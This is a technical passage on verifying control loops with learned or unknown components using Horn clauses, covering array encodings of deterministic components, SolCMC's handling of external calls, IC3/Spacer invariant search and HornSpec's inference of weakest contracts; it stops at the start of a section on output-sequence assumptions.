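Consider a loop that pays invoices. It sends invoice d to the component, which reads it and returns an amount. If the amount is at most 100, the loop asks about the same invoice again and pays whatever comes back. No payment may exceed 100. With Amt(d, a) for "the component may answer a for invoice d" and a havoc on the answers, the clauses are:

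- true → Amt(d, a)
- Amt(d, a) ∧ a ≤ 100 ∧ Amt(d, b) → Pay(b)
- Pay(b) ∧ b > 100 → false

A solver will report a violation in which the component returns 50 for invoice 7 and later returns 500 for the same invoice. This is a real bug if the component is a language model that samples its output, and the fix is to query the model once and store the result. If the component is a deterministic network, the report is a false alarm, because the same invoice always gets the same result.

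The clauses do not encode that the component is a function, with exactly one output for each input. Adding the query Amt(d, a) ∧ Amt(d, b) ∧ a ≠ b → false does not solve this. The havoc clause puts every possible output into Amt, so the query fails whatever the loop does. Without the havoc clause, the solver can satisfy the query by making Amt empty.

A small program in the paper by Prabhu and colleagues has the same difficulty. It calls an unknown function twice and, unless the first result is 5, asserts that the two results are equal. For each integer n, the solver can satisfy the clauses by assuming that the function returns only n. This gives infinitely many solutions, none of which can be weakened. The program only needs the function to return the same number both times, whatever that number is, but no single relation expresses this condition.

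An array solves the problem. In the logic that solvers use, an array m assigns exactly one value m[d] to every index d, so it can stand for a complete table of the component's answers. The clauses carry the array along as an extra argument and never change it:

- true → Top(m)
- Top(m) ∧ m[d] ≤ 100 → Ready(m, d)
- Ready(m, d) → Pay(m[d])
- Pay(b) ∧ b > 100 → false

The clauses now have a solution in which Top(m) is always true, Ready(m, d) means m[d] ≤ 100, and Pay(b) means b ≤ 100. The clauses hold for every array, so the proof covers every possible function, and we don't need to know which one the network computes. Ready needs m as an argument because otherwise the next clause could use a different array, and the false alarm would return.

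SolCMC replaces some cryptographic operations with uninterpreted functions, including the hash functions keccak256 and ripemd160, and ecrecover, which recovers a signer's address from a signature. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and its internals are far too complicated for a solver to analyze. The only constraint on each uninterpreted function is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Relations in Horn clauses cannot take functions as arguments, so SolCMC represents these functions as arrays and passes them unchanged from clause to clause.

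In one of the manual's examples, a program calls ecrecover twice with equal arguments and asserts that the two addresses match. SolCMC cannot compute ecrecover, but it proves the assertion by assuming that equal inputs give equal outputs. This assumption is not enough to prove that two different documents have different fingerprints, because a function may give the same output for different inputs.

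The function assumption is weaker than one that some tools offer. In Certora's verifier, a CONSTANT summary makes every call to a method return the same result, even when the arguments differ. Applied to the estimate loop, it would give every job the same estimate, so the proof would not cover an ordinary estimator. Even the function assumption holds only if the network runs without random sampling, its arithmetic is reproducible, and nobody installs a new version between the two calls.

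### Components with memory

A component that remembers earlier inputs is not a function of its current input alone. A language model with a conversation history may answer the same question differently the second time. A recurrent network may also give different outputs for the same input, because it carries an internal state from one input to the next. Solidity gives this as the reason calls to other programs are hard to treat as uninterpreted functions, since their results might depend on stored variables.

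Havoc needs no change when the component has memory, because it allows every answer at every step and therefore any sequence of answers. A contract on single answers, such as c ≤ e, also works as long as the component meets it whatever its memory contains. Assumptions about earlier steps are harder to handle.

Suppose the estimate loop never receives the true costs, perhaps because the bills go to another department. It keeps a total t of the estimates for the jobs it has run, and its guard tests t + e ≤ 100. The true total s may go up to 110, to allow for error. A contract that lets each estimate be up to 10 too low does not guarantee s ≤ 110, because the errors add up. Twelve jobs that cost 10 each but are estimated at 0 take s to 120 while t is still 0.

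The component, however, does see the bills and adjusts its later estimates, so that its total shortfall never exceeds 10. To express this, M needs two more arguments, h for the shortfall before the job and h′ for the shortfall after it:

- 0 ≤ c ∧ h′ = h + c − e ∧ h′ ≤ 10 → M(h, c, e, h′)
- Inv(s, t, h) ∧ M(h, c, e, h′) ∧ t + e ≤ 100 → Inv(s + c, t + e, h′)

The condition s = t + h ∧ t ≤ 100 ∧ h ≤ 10 is an inductive invariant when s, t and h all start at 0. A job adds c to s, e to t and c − e to h, so the equation still holds afterwards. The invariant implies that s never exceeds 110. The variable h need not correspond to anything stored inside the component. It records only the part of the history that the contract mentions, which for a language model is much easier to handle than the full conversation.

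### Components that act while the loop waits

So far, the component has affected the loop only through its answer. A component with access to tools might also change the loop's state before it answers. In the budget loop, it could trigger a settlement while the loop still holds an old copy of r, causing the double counting that took s to 160 in the previous section. A havoc on the answer alone would not reveal this bug, because the proposal is acceptable.

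Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain and not contracts in the sense used so far, constantly face this problem. Many of them hold money, and they call other programs that may call them back before returning (reentrancy). According to Solidity, SolCMC treats every call to another program as a call to unknown code, even when the source is available, because the deployed program might be different. The same caution makes sense for a learned component that its owner will retrain.

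SolCMC does not let the unknown code change the caller's variables at will, however. On a blockchain, outside code can change them only by calling the program's public functions, and Marescotti and colleagues build this restriction into the clauses. Let x stand for all of the program's stored variables, and let S(x, x′) summarise what one call to a particular public function can do. (The full version also lists arguments and return values.) A further relation E(x, x′) describes what unknown code can do to the program before it returns:

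- true → E(x, x)
- E(x, x′) ∧ S(x′, x″) → E(x, x″), with one such clause for each public function

The base clause covers unknown code that makes no calls into the program, and it prevents the solver from making E empty. Each other clause adds one more call after any sequence of calls, so E covers any number of calls in any order. Wherever the program calls unknown code, the translator inserts E to relate the state before the call to the state after it, and leaves the returned value unconstrained.

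Certora's alternatives show why this is useful. Its most cautious summary, HAVOC_ALL, lets the unknown method change any program's state arbitrarily. That is sound, but it discards everything known about the state before the call, so true properties often cannot be proved. A milder summary, HAVOC_ECF, assumes that the unknown method does not change the caller's state, so a proof that relies on it does not cover callbacks. HAVOC_ECF is the default for most calls to unknown code that could change state.

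The solver has to find an invariant for E along with all the others. The Ethereum Foundation's *smtchecker and synthesis of external functions* (2021) gives an example in which a program sets a lock, calls unknown code, and then asserts that a variable x has not changed. Public functions that could change x cannot run while the lock is set. Spacer found the necessary invariant by itself: if the lock is set before the call, then it is still set afterwards and x is the same. If the programmer removes the lock from the function that sets x, the tool reports that the unknown code can break the assertion by calling that function once.

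Some violations need a longer attack. Another program in the same post has two counters and a public function to increase each. It asserts, after an unknown call, that the first counter is below 3 or the second is below 1. SolCMC found an attack in which the unknown code increases the first counter three times and the second once. In a simplified version of a real token type, it found that the sender of a payment, when notified of the transfer, could deposit more money, changing a total that the programmer expected to stay fixed.

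Marescotti and colleagues read a "safe" verdict as proof that no outside program can violate the assertions through any sequence of such calls, and a counterexample as a sign that somebody could write a program that does. They tried the tool on 77 deployed contracts and replayed the counterexamples for all seven that it found unsafe, and each one caused a run-time exception. A blockchain is open to anyone, so an attack that somebody could write should be taken seriously. With a learned component, the same kind of counterexample is weaker evidence of danger, because the component may never produce the sequence of outputs and tool calls that would break the loop.

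SolCMC is still maintained. Solidity 0.8.37, released in September 2026, began warning users that the checker's other engine, which searches only up to a bound, is being phased out.

Treating known code as unknown causes false alarms. *Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools* (2024) includes an assertion that always holds because of how the called program works, yet both SolCMC and Certora's verifier reported a possible violation. SolCMC can instead trust the called program's source code, but with that option it took about eight minutes to check an assertion in a program of a few lines, compared with a few seconds under the default setting. The cautious default can be faster because it gives the solver less code to analyze.

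## How does an IC3-style solver search for the invariant?

An engineer who sees a settlement take the budget loop from s = 100, r = 5 to s = 105 can tell that the invariant needs a condition on s + r. An IC3-style solver finds the same condition by a fixed procedure. It builds the invariant from lemmas, small conditions that each rule out some states, and looks for a new lemma whenever it finds a state that could lead to a bad one.

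Aaron Bradley introduced the first such solver, IC3, in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (2011) to verify hardware designs, where every variable is true or false. Most model checkers then either computed whole sets of reachable states or unrolled the system step by step. Bradley wanted a solver to work more like a human verifier, who proves easy lemmas first and uses them to prove harder ones. Researchers also call the method property directed reachability (PDR).

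### Why one lemma at a time is not enough

Bradley's *Understanding IC3* illustrates the human strategy with a program that starts with x = y = 1 and repeatedly replaces the pair (x, y) with (x + 1, y + x). Induction alone cannot prove that y ≥ 1 always holds, because the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies the claim but leads to y = 0. But x ≥ 0 is inductive by itself, and the induction for y ≥ 1 succeeds once x ≥ 0 is assumed, so y ≥ 1 is called inductive relative to x ≥ 0. Similarly, in the budget loop, s + r ≤ 100 is inductive by itself, and s ≤ 100 is inductive relative to it.

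The strategy fails if the program instead replaces (x, y) with (x + y, y + x). Then x ≥ 0 depends on y and y ≥ 1 depends on x, so neither is inductive alone, although the two together are. A prover can handle this case by assuming the claim while it proves the lemma. But groups of lemmas that are inductive only together are common, and they were the main weakness of FSIS, Bradley's earlier tool. When FSIS found no single lemma that excluded a troublesome state, it added that state to the bad states and kept searching backwards, with no information about which states were close to the start.

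In IC3, a new lemma only has to hold for a limited number of steps, and the solver determines later whether it holds for any number of steps.

### Frames, obligations and lemmas

IC3 keeps a sequence of frames F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Each frame is a list of lemmas that are true in every state the system can reach within that many steps. It may also allow states that the system never reaches. The frames satisfy four conditions:

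- F₀ is exactly the initial condition.
- Each frame allows every state that the frame before it allows.
- One step from a state in Fᵢ always leads to a state in Fᵢ₊₁.
- No frame that the solver has finished contains a bad state.

The solver tries to make two neighbouring frames, Fᵢ and Fᵢ₊₁, allow exactly the same states. When they do, the third condition becomes Fᵢ(x) ∧ Tr(x, x′) → Fᵢ(x′), which is consecution. Since Fᵢ also contains the initial states and no bad ones, it is an inductive invariant.

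A proof obligation is a set of states together with a level i. To discharge it, the solver must show that the system cannot reach any of those states within i steps. After checking that no initial state is bad, the search runs as follows, starting with N = 1:

1. Open a frame F_N with no lemmas, and make the bad states an obligation at level N.
2. Take the obligation with the lowest level, i, and check whether one step from Fᵢ₋₁ can reach any of its states.
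3. If a step can, the query returns a state from which it starts. If that state is an initial one, the chain of obligations describes a real run into a bad state, and the answer is "unsafe". Otherwise, generalise it to a set of similar predecessors, and make that set an obligation at level i − 1.
4. If no step can, block the obligation: find a lemma that excludes its states and preferably many others, and add it to Fᵢ and all earlier frames.
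5. Once no obligations remain, push lemmas forward. If one step from Fᵢ always leads to a state that satisfies a lemma of Fᵢ, add that lemma to Fᵢ₊₁.
6. If two neighbouring frames now agree, answer "safe" and return the frame. Otherwise, increase N by 1 and go back to the first step.

Pushing handles lemmas that depend on each other. In step 5, the solver can assume everything in Fᵢ, so if Fᵢ contains both x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, it can use each to prove the other and push both forward.

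Generalisation in step 4 is simple for hardware. Suppose a circuit has three stored bits a, b and c, and the solver has shown that the values 1, 0, 1 are unreachable within i steps. The obvious lemma is "a is 0, or b is 1, or c is 0", which excludes only that state. The solver then tries dropping parts of the lemma. If "a is 0 or b is 1" also passes the check, it excludes two states, and each further part dropped doubles that number. The check may assume the lemma held before the step, which allows much shorter lemmas to pass.

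For a circuit, the search always ends, because each frame allows at least the states of the one before and a circuit has finitely many states, so the frames cannot keep growing. Each query covers only one step of the circuit, so it takes less computation than a query about a long unrolling. Bradley says that bounded unrolling is often faster at finding bugs, but that industrial users have found deep bugs with IC3 that other formal methods missed.

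### The search on the budget loop

The same steps work on the budget loop, with an SMT solver deciding the queries about integers. The initial state is s = 0, r = 0, and the bad states have s > 100. This run was worked out by hand, and an actual solver might pick different lemmas.

| Query | Answer | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Can one step from the start reach s > 100? | No | Adds s ≤ 100 to F₁ |
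| Can one step from F₁ reach s > 100? | Yes, by settling from s = 100, r = 5 | Makes s + r > 100 an obligation at level 1 |
| Can one step from the start reach s + r > 100? | No, the guard prevents it | Adds s + r ≤ 100 to F₁ |
| Can one step from F₁ reach s > 100 now? | No | Adds s ≤ 100 to F₂ |
| Can one step from F₁ reach s + r > 100? | No | Pushes s + r ≤ 100 to F₂ |

F₁ and F₂ now contain the same two lemmas, so the search ends with the invariant s ≤ 100 ∧ s + r ≤ 100, the same one found by hand earlier.

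With the faulty guard s + a ≤ 100, which ignores pending payments, the first four rows stay the same, because a single proposal from the start still cannot exceed 100. The push in the last row fails. F₁ allows the state s = 0, r = 100, and the faulty guard accepts another 100 there, which takes s + r to 200. F₂ therefore lacks the second lemma, and the solver opens level 3 and works backwards from the bad states:

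- A settlement can reach s > 100 from any state with s + r > 100, which becomes an obligation at level 2.
- An accepted proposal can reach s + r > 100 from any state with r > 0, since the component can propose 100 − s and bring the total to 100 + r. This becomes an obligation at level 1.
- A proposal from the start can reach r > 0.

The chain ends at the initial state, so the bug is real. One run that fits the chain is to propose 100 twice and then settle, which leaves s = 200. No shorter run produces the bug, because the solver had already excluded s > 100 from F₁ and F₂.

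With proposals of at most 1, the chain is much longer. The obligation s + r > 100 leads back to s + r > 99, then to s + r > 98, and so on down to s + r > 0, so the solver must reach level 102 before it can report the bug. Jiang notes that any solver that reasons one rule application at a time must go through every step of such a derivation. To avoid this, Jiang uses a language model to propose relations that span many steps.

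### What arithmetic requires

Moving from bits to integers is harder than it looks from the table. *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025), which describes a verification tool with its own version of PDR, notes that the algorithm handles Boolean variables efficiently but needs abstraction to reason about integers. For example, the solver may have to exclude the state s = 100, r = 5. A hardware solver would drop parts of "s ≠ 100 or r ≠ 5", which gives at best a lemma that excludes one value of s or r. The solver could then find s = 100, r = 6, then s = 100, r = 7, and so on without end.

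Krystof Hoder and Nikolaj Bjørner extended PDR to arithmetic and nonlinear Horn clauses in 2012, in an algorithm known as generalised PDR (GPDR). *Inductive Approach to Spacer* (Tsukada and Unno, 2024) describes what the frames mean for Horn clauses. The solver splits the unknown relation Inv into copies, one for each number of steps, and each inductive clause leads from one copy to the next. Because no copy depends on itself, the solver can always determine whether a solution for the copies exists, provided it can decide the constraints. It then looks among the copies for a solution of the original clauses. For a nonlinear clause, the copies form a tree, since each derivation can branch.

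GPDR obtains its lemmas by interpolation. Let A be a formula describing the states that one step from Fᵢ₋₁ can reach, and let B be a formula describing the states in the obligation. If A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula I that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only the variables they share, which here represent the state after the step. I is therefore true in every state the step can reach and false in every state of the obligation, as a lemma should be. The SMT solver can construct I from its proof that A and B contradict each other.

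*Global Guidance for Local Generalization in Model Checking* (Govind V K, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of the difference this makes. To block the state x = 1, y = 1, a solver that only drops parts of the state's description would learn "x ≠ 1 or y ≠ 1" or something shorter. Interpolation might instead produce x ≠ y, a relation between the variables that the invariant may need.

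There are usually many interpolants. In the first row of the table, one step from the start leads to s = 0 and r ≤ 100, so s ≤ 0, s ≤ 57 and s ≤ 100 are all interpolants. If the solver picks s ≤ 0, it can't push that lemma, because a settlement makes s positive. It then learns s ≤ 100 at level 2, and the search finishes one level later. A poor choice has little effect here, but in other loops the solver can keep making poor choices forever.

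Spacer's main addition is model-based projection, a technique for finding the predecessors in step 3. *SMT-based Model Checking for Recursive Programs* (Komuravelli, Gurfinkel and Chaki, 2014) introduced it. In the budget loop, the states that can reach s > 100 in one step are those with s > 100 or s + r > 100. To derive this condition, a solver has to eliminate the variables for the proposed amount and the values after the step, which is called quantifier elimination. For a large program, the resulting formula can be enormous, with a separate case for each path through the code.

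Model-based projection computes only the case that contains the state the SMT solver found. The SMT solver found that settling from s = 100, r = 5 reaches s > 100, so the projection returns s + r > 100. Different starting states may give different cases, but a fixed formula has only finitely many, and together they cover every predecessor. The solver can therefore work through all the cases instead of enumerating states one at a time.

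Tsukada and Unno show that this makes the two algorithms close. If the projection in their version of Spacer returns only the state that the SMT solver found, the algorithm becomes a procedure like GPDR and loses only the guarantee of finitely many cases.

Komuravelli and colleagues give a program on which that loss matters. One procedure counts x and y up together, and another adds 1 to x. The property is that the new value is at least y. GPDR derives that y ≤ 1 if x < 2, then that y ≤ 2 if x < 3, and so on, without ever finding the simple lemma y ≤ x. This happens at a fixed limit on call depth, so GPDR never reaches deeper runs, where another program might have a bug. They saw the same behaviour in Z3's implementation.

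On ordinary programs, Spacer and Z3's GPDR differed mainly in speed. With 30 minutes for each of 799 C programs, Spacer proved 249 safe and GPDR proved 245, and both found bugs in 509. Spacer was faster on most of them.

### Procedures and their summaries

When a control loop calls functions, the solver has to determine what each function can do as well as which states the loop can reach. Spacer analyses each function separately instead of copying its body into every call. For each function, it keeps an over-approximation, which includes everything the function can do and perhaps more, and an under-approximation, which includes only behaviour the solver has confirmed.

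Komuravelli and colleagues demonstrate this with a main program that applies a function T to a number m once, then a function D twice. D subtracts 1. T returns its input unchanged if it is zero or negative. Otherwise it subtracts 2, calls itself on the result, and adds 1 to the returned value. The property is that the original m is at least 4 more than twice the final m.

1. At first the solver knows nothing about T or D, so either could return anything, and a violation looks possible. It examines D and records a confirmed behaviour: D can return its input minus 1.
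2. With this fact standing in for both calls to D, a violation is still possible if T can return more than half its input, for example by returning 3 unchanged. The solver checks T without nested calls, finds that it cannot do this, and learns that T's input is always at least twice its output.
3. The solver still lacks an upper limit on what D returns. It learns that D's output is at most its input minus 1.
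4. These two over-approximations prove the property for calls of limited depth. The solver then checks that T's body satisfies its lemma whenever the recursive call does. It does, so the lemma holds at every depth and the program is safe.

In step 2, the solver used the confirmed fact about D twice without reopening D's code. The solver also builds counterexamples from confirmed facts, because a violation made only of confirmed behaviour must be a genuine run. It uses over-approximations, such as the earlier summary of the budget loop's guard function, "s + r′ ≤ 100 or r′ = r", to rule out violations that only look possible.

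*Compositional Verification of Procedural Programs using Horn Clauses over Integers and Arrays* (2015) calls the two descriptions may summaries and must summaries. It presents Spacer as a general framework that needs, for each kind of data, an SMT solver that returns example values, a projection procedure and an interpolation procedure. Spacer can therefore handle the clauses in which an array represents a deterministic component's table of answers.

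### Why the search may never end

Tsukada and Unno give the example of a number x that starts between 2 and 8 and doubles at every step, where the bad states are those with x < −5. The program is safe, but the solver may still fail to prove it. After five steps, x is at most 256. Both "2 ≤ x ≤ 256" and "x ≥ 0" are true of every state reached so far, and both exclude the bad states. But only "x ≥ 0" is inductive, because one more step takes 256 to 512. A solver that keeps choosing lemmas like "2 ≤ x ≤ 256" will raise the upper limit at every level and never reach two equal frames.

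Better rules for choosing lemmas can make divergence rarer, but none can prevent it in every case. A loop with two unbounded counters and a record of the next instruction can simulate any computer program, so a solver that always gave the right answer about such loops could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Govind V K and colleagues collected three short loops that have simple invariants but are difficult for Spacer. In one of them, a and b both start at 0, and each step replaces a with a + b and b with b + 1. The bad states are those with a < 0. The formula a ≥ 0 ∧ b ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant that excludes them.

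Spacer works backwards from a < 0, which a step can reach from states where a + b < 0. Their predecessors satisfy a + 2b < −1, the next ones a + 3b < −3, and the next a + 4b < −6. Spacer blocks each set by learning its negation, so it collects the lemmas a + b ≥ 0, a + 2b ≥ −1, a + 3b ≥ −3 and so on without end.

These lemmas are all correct, but they describe the states that lead to a < 0 too exactly. If b = −m for some positive m, the loop subtracts m, then m − 1, and so on down to 1 from a before b returns to 0, for a total of m(m + 1)/2. Such a state is harmless only if a is at least that large, so the border between harmless and dangerous states is a curve. Each lemma's border is a straight line, and no finite number of straight lines traces the curve exactly. The invariant a ≥ 0 ∧ b ≥ 0 avoids the problem by also excluding harmless states that the loop never reaches, such as a = 100,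 b = −1.

### Global guidance

Someone reading the list of lemmas would soon notice the pattern, but Spacer chooses each lemma from a single step. Govind V K and colleagues added "global guidance", which makes the solver compare its lemmas with one another. The solver groups lemmas that have the same form and differ only in their numbers, then applies three new rules to the groups.

The Concretize rule solves the example above. In the group a + b ≥ 0, a + 2b ≥ −1, a + 3b ≥ −3, the coefficient of b keeps changing, which suggests that the solver is approximating a curve. Concretize replaces the current obligation with a smaller one in which a and b appear separately. For instance, it can replace a + 3b ≤ −4 with a ≤ 32 ∧ b ≤ −12. Every state in the smaller set is also in the original one, since a + 3b is then at most 32 − 36 = −4. Blocking the smaller set requires a simpler lemma, and after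 some further steps the solver finds b ≥ 0, the missing half of the invariant.

Subsume replaces a group of lemmas with one that implies them all. Suppose the solver has separately excluded x = 2 with y ≤ 3, x = 4 with y ≤ 5, and x = 8 with y ≤ 9. Subsume produces a candidate lemma that excludes y ≤ x + 1 for every even x from 2 to 8. The solver adds this lemma only to the frames where it passes the usual check. Subsume solves another of the three loops, on which plain Spacer learns a separate lemma for each value of a constant k. The search can be fragile, since swapping two lines of this loop makes it trivial for plain Spacer without changing what the program does.

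The third rule, Conjecture, handles thresholds, which are common in control loops. Suppose three counters a, b and c start at 0 and rise together, and the property is that b = c whenever a ≥ 100. Plain Spacer proves that a is below 100 after one step, then after two steps, and so on, and it takes 100 levels to find the real reason, which is that b always equals c. Conjecture applies when the solver keeps blocking the same obligation through the condition on a. The rule drops that condition, and the solver tries to show that b ≠ c is unreachable for any a. In this example, it quickly succeeds.

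Concretize and Conjecture can both create new obligations endlessly, so the solver could get stuck at one depth. GSpacer, the version of Spacer with these rules, prevents this by setting a fixed limit for each pattern of lemmas and no longer applying the two rules to a pattern that reaches it.

With a limit of ten minutes per problem, plain Spacer at its best setting proved 163 of the 2018 competition's problems safe, and GSpacer proved 214. On the 2019 problems, they proved 193 and 202 safe, respectively. The two solvers found about the same number of bugs. With interpolation switched off, plain Spacer proved only 123 of the 2018 problems and 125 of the 2019 problems safe, while GSpacer still proved 214 and 200. GSpacer's comparisons between lemmas had evidently replaced most of what interpolation contributed. According to *Competition Report* (2021), one configuration in Spacer's entry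 that year used global guidance.

### Does Spacer always find a bug that exists?

A solver that cannot always prove safety may still be guaranteed to find every bug given enough time, a property called refutational completeness. Komuravelli and colleagues claimed this property for Spacer and gave a proof, which relies on the solver finishing its work at each depth so that it eventually gets deep enough to reach the bug.

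The claim went unrefuted for years until Tsukada and Unno published a counterexample in *Software Model-Checking as Cyclic-Proof Search* (2021). Model-based projection returns finitely many cases only for a fixed formula. When a clause has two relations on its left, the formula that Spacer projects also contains Spacer's current frame for one of those relations, and that frame changes whenever the solver learns a lemma. Projection may then keep producing new cases, and the solver can stay at one depth forever. The 2015 version for arrays introduced two more ways to fail. One is that it pools the confirmed states of all levels into a single set, which removes another limit that the proof needs.

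The counterexample depends on a badly chosen projection procedure. Tsukada and Unno point out that Z3's particular procedure may have some property that prevents the failure, but nobody has shown that it does. A "safe" answer is unaffected, since another tool can check the invariant. But engineers cannot assume that Spacer will find any bug if they wait long enough.

The fix is to copy the frame before the solver starts generating predecessors, and to use that copy in every projection until it has finished. Tsukada and Unno built this into a new solver, MuCyc. Its code is a set of recursive functions, each of which strengthens a frame by first calling itself on the frames below. Users can switch individual features on and off.

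They tested the variants on 1,972 competition problems, which gives a rough idea of how much each technique helps. A basic version using single states as predecessors, as GPDR does, proved 605 problems safe and 486 unsafe. Model-based projection raised these figures to 795 and 521. Adding the rule that pushes lemmas to the next level raised the number proved safe to 909. The repair itself made little difference to the model-based projection results, giving 787 safe and 519 unsafe when the solver refreshed its saved copy as often as the proof allows. With an older copy, the number proved safe fell to 676.

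## How can the weakest sufficient contract be computed?

An IC3-style solver takes the contract as given and searches for the invariant. In the estimate loop, the engineer supplied the contract c ≤ e, so the learned component must never underestimate the cost of a job, and few estimators are that reliable. A weaker contract might also keep spending within 100, and more components would meet it. To find one, we can treat the contract as unknown too and look for the weakest one under which an invariant still exists.

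### Weakest contracts for the estimate loop

Let c and e be non-negative integers, and fix the invariant 0 ≤ s ≤ 100. The clause Run then requires s + c ≤ 100 for every s between 0 and 100 that passes the guard s + e ≤ 100. A pair (c, e) may belong to M exactly when this holds.

If e > 100, no s passes the guard, so the job never runs and its cost c doesn't matter. If e ≤ 100, the worst case is s = 100 − e, the largest value that passes. For that s, s + c ≤ 100 exactly when c ≤ e. The weakest contract for this invariant is therefore "c ≤ e or e > 100".

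This contract is slightly weaker than c ≤ e because it relies on a stronger invariant. The earlier proof used s ≤ 100, which also allows negative values of s that the loop never reaches. At s = −50, an estimate of 120 passes the guard, and a job that costs 151 then takes s to 101. With that invariant, the weakest sufficient contract is c ≤ e.

We cannot add any pair to the contract "c ≤ e or e > 100", whichever invariant we choose. Suppose we add a pair with e ≤ 100 and c > e. The contract already allows accurate estimates, so one job can bring s to exactly 100 − e. A job with the new pair then passes the guard and takes s above 100. The contract is therefore a maximal solution, which means that no other solution is strictly weaker. A strictly weaker solution would allow everything this one does and something more.

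However, there can be several maximal contracts. If every job has c = 2 and the component always answers e = 1, it underestimates every job, but the loop is still safe. The total s rises from 0 in steps of 2, so the guard s + 1 ≤ 100 last passes at s = 98, and s stops at 100. The contract "c ≤ e or e > 100" excludes the pair c = 2, e = 1.

The new contract, weakened as far as possible, is "c is even and c ≤ e + 1, or e > 100". Its invariant is that s is even and between 0 and 100. This contract would suit a service whose prices are all multiples of 2. It excludes the pair c = 1, e = 1, which the other contract allows, so neither is weaker than the other. We also can't merge them, because ninety-nine jobs with c = e = 1 would bring s to 99, and a job with c = 2, e = 1 would then take it to 101.

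A tool that looks for the weakest contract therefore has to choose, and in a loop like this one it only has to choose the invariant. Once the invariant is fixed, we can test each pair separately, and the weakest contract is the set of pairs that pass. This fails if a single step calls the component twice, because a pair may then be safe only if the contract excludes some other pair.

### Computing contracts and invariants together

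In 2016, Albarghouthi and colleagues posed the general problem, in which a program calls several unknown procedures. Their method starts with a candidate specification for each procedure, uses a verifier to look for a path on which the program fails, and then uses that path to improve the candidates. The researchers used it to infer specifications of the operating-system routines that device drivers call.

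The central operation is multi-abduction. Abduction means inferring a missing hypothesis from which a given conclusion would follow. In multi-abduction, several hypotheses are missing, and each may contain only its own variables. Suppose that inv(x) and g(y) together must imply y ≥ x. The method uses an SMT solver to find values that satisfy y ≥ x, such as x = 0 and y = 0. It takes these as the first hypotheses and weakens each as far as possible while the two together still imply y ≥ x, which gives x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0. If the solver had returned 19 for both, the result would have been x ≤ 19 and y ≥ 19.

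Either split satisfies this implication, but another clause may rule one out. Prabhu and colleagues point out that the 2016 method does not directly handle inductive clauses, which any program with a loop needs. Their tool, HornSpec, solves for the contracts and invariants at the same time.

Take the earlier program for which Spacer made the unknown functions f and g empty. It has three clauses:

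- x = 19 → inv(x)
- inv(x) ∧ f(z) → inv(x + z)
- inv(x) ∧ g(y) ∧ y < x → false

HornSpec starts with every relation set to "true" and repairs one failing clause at a time. Backward propagation strengthens relations on the left of the clause, while forward propagation rebuilds the relation on the right from whatever the left allows.

| Failing clause | Repair | New candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Backward, by splitting y ≥ x at 0 | inv is x ≤ 0, g is y ≥ 0 |
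| Loop step | Backward, on f, which has no condition yet | f is z ≤ 0 |
| Start | Forward, from x = 19 | inv is x ≤ 19 |
| Query | Backward, on g | g is y ≥ 19 |

The start clause has no relation on its left to strengthen, so HornSpec has to weaken inv instead. It drops x ≤ 0, splits x = 19 into x ≤ 19 and x ≥ 19, and discards x ≥ 19 because adding a negative z would break it. In the last row, strengthening inv again would only bring back x ≤ 0, so HornSpec strengthens g. All three clauses now hold.

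HornSpec also checks for vacuity throughout the search, which rules out Spacer's answer. When a candidate is vacuous, HornSpec drops conditions from it until it no longer is.

The result in the table is already maximal. Suppose HornSpec had instead found the stricter solution in which f returns only −1 and g returns only 19. To test for maximality, it asks an SMT solver whether any relation could take one more value with every clause still true. The solver might answer with 0 for f and 20 for g, which is a counterexample to maximality. HornSpec then adds two clauses for f, and a similar pair for g:

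- z = −1 → f(z)
- z ≠ −1 ∧ p(z) → f(z)

Here p is a new relation. A non-vacuous solution cannot leave p empty or make the left side of the second clause unsatisfiable, so f must still contain −1 and at least one new value. HornSpec solves the enlarged set of clauses and repeats the test until it finds nothing to add.

The test appears to accept some solutions that are not maximal, although Prabhu and colleagues state a theorem that it is exact. It checks only whether one value can be added to each relation, but a weaker solution may need many new values at once. Suppose a relation must contain 0 and, for every x it contains, also x + 2 and x − 2. The even numbers are a solution, and the set of all integers is a weaker one. Adding a single odd number to the even numbers does not give a solution, so the test would wrongly classify the even numbers as maximal. A contract that HornSpec returns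 is still sufficient for safety, but it might be stricter than necessary.

HornSpec also lets the user require maximality only for chosen relations. For a control loop, the contract should be the only one chosen. If Inv is included too, the invariant s ≤ 100 with the contract c ≤ e is also a maximal solution of the estimate loop, because its invariant is weaker than 0 ≤ s ≤ 100 even though its contract is stricter.

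Prabhu and colleagues tested HornSpec on 65 problems in linear integer arithmetic, 43 of which they made by deleting relations and clauses from competition benchmarks. No existing tool did the same job. For comparison, they kept HornSpec's weakening loop and replaced its core solver with either CVC4, which builds candidate formulas from a grammar, or Z3's general SMT solver. With 100 seconds per problem, HornSpec found maximal solutions for 54 problems, compared with 21 for CVC4 and 5 for Z3. (The paper's evaluation section gives 23 for CVC4.)

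The gap was smaller when any non-vacuous solution was accepted, with HornSpec solving 60 problems, CVC4 51 and Z3 23. HornSpec found maximal solutions to 54 problems. Its first solution was already maximal in 39 of them, and the others needed one or two rounds of weakening. The problems were small, averaging seven clauses and four unknown relations, so the results do not show that the method would work on clauses translated from a large controller. Prabhu's thesis extends the approach to preconditions of programs that manipulate arrays.

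### Specifications for network routers

An ordinary CHC solver is enough when the clauses prevent empty relations. *CB-VER* (Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues, 2026) uses Spacer to derive specifications for the routers in a computer network. Each router has two unknown relations, one for the routes it may select at any time and one for the routes it eventually settles on. The user supplies a graph of how settled routes spread from one router to the next. The first relation always contains the router's initial route, and the graph's starting points and edges ensure that the second is never empty either.

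In all but one experiment on synthetic data-centre networks, this approach was faster than a verifier that analyses the whole network at once. The speedup ranged from 1.3 times for one property to 22–27 times for another.

The routers' configurations are available, so the clauses require each specification to cover everything the router can do. Any solution that proves the property is therefore enough, and Zhang and colleagues do not look for the weakest. With a learned component, the clauses do not guarantee that the component meets the contract. That has to be shown separately, and a needlessly strict contract makes it harder to show.

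### Assumptions about sequences of outputs

The published tests of HornSpec and CB-VER involve no learned components. Research on learned components has addressed the same question without Horn clauses.

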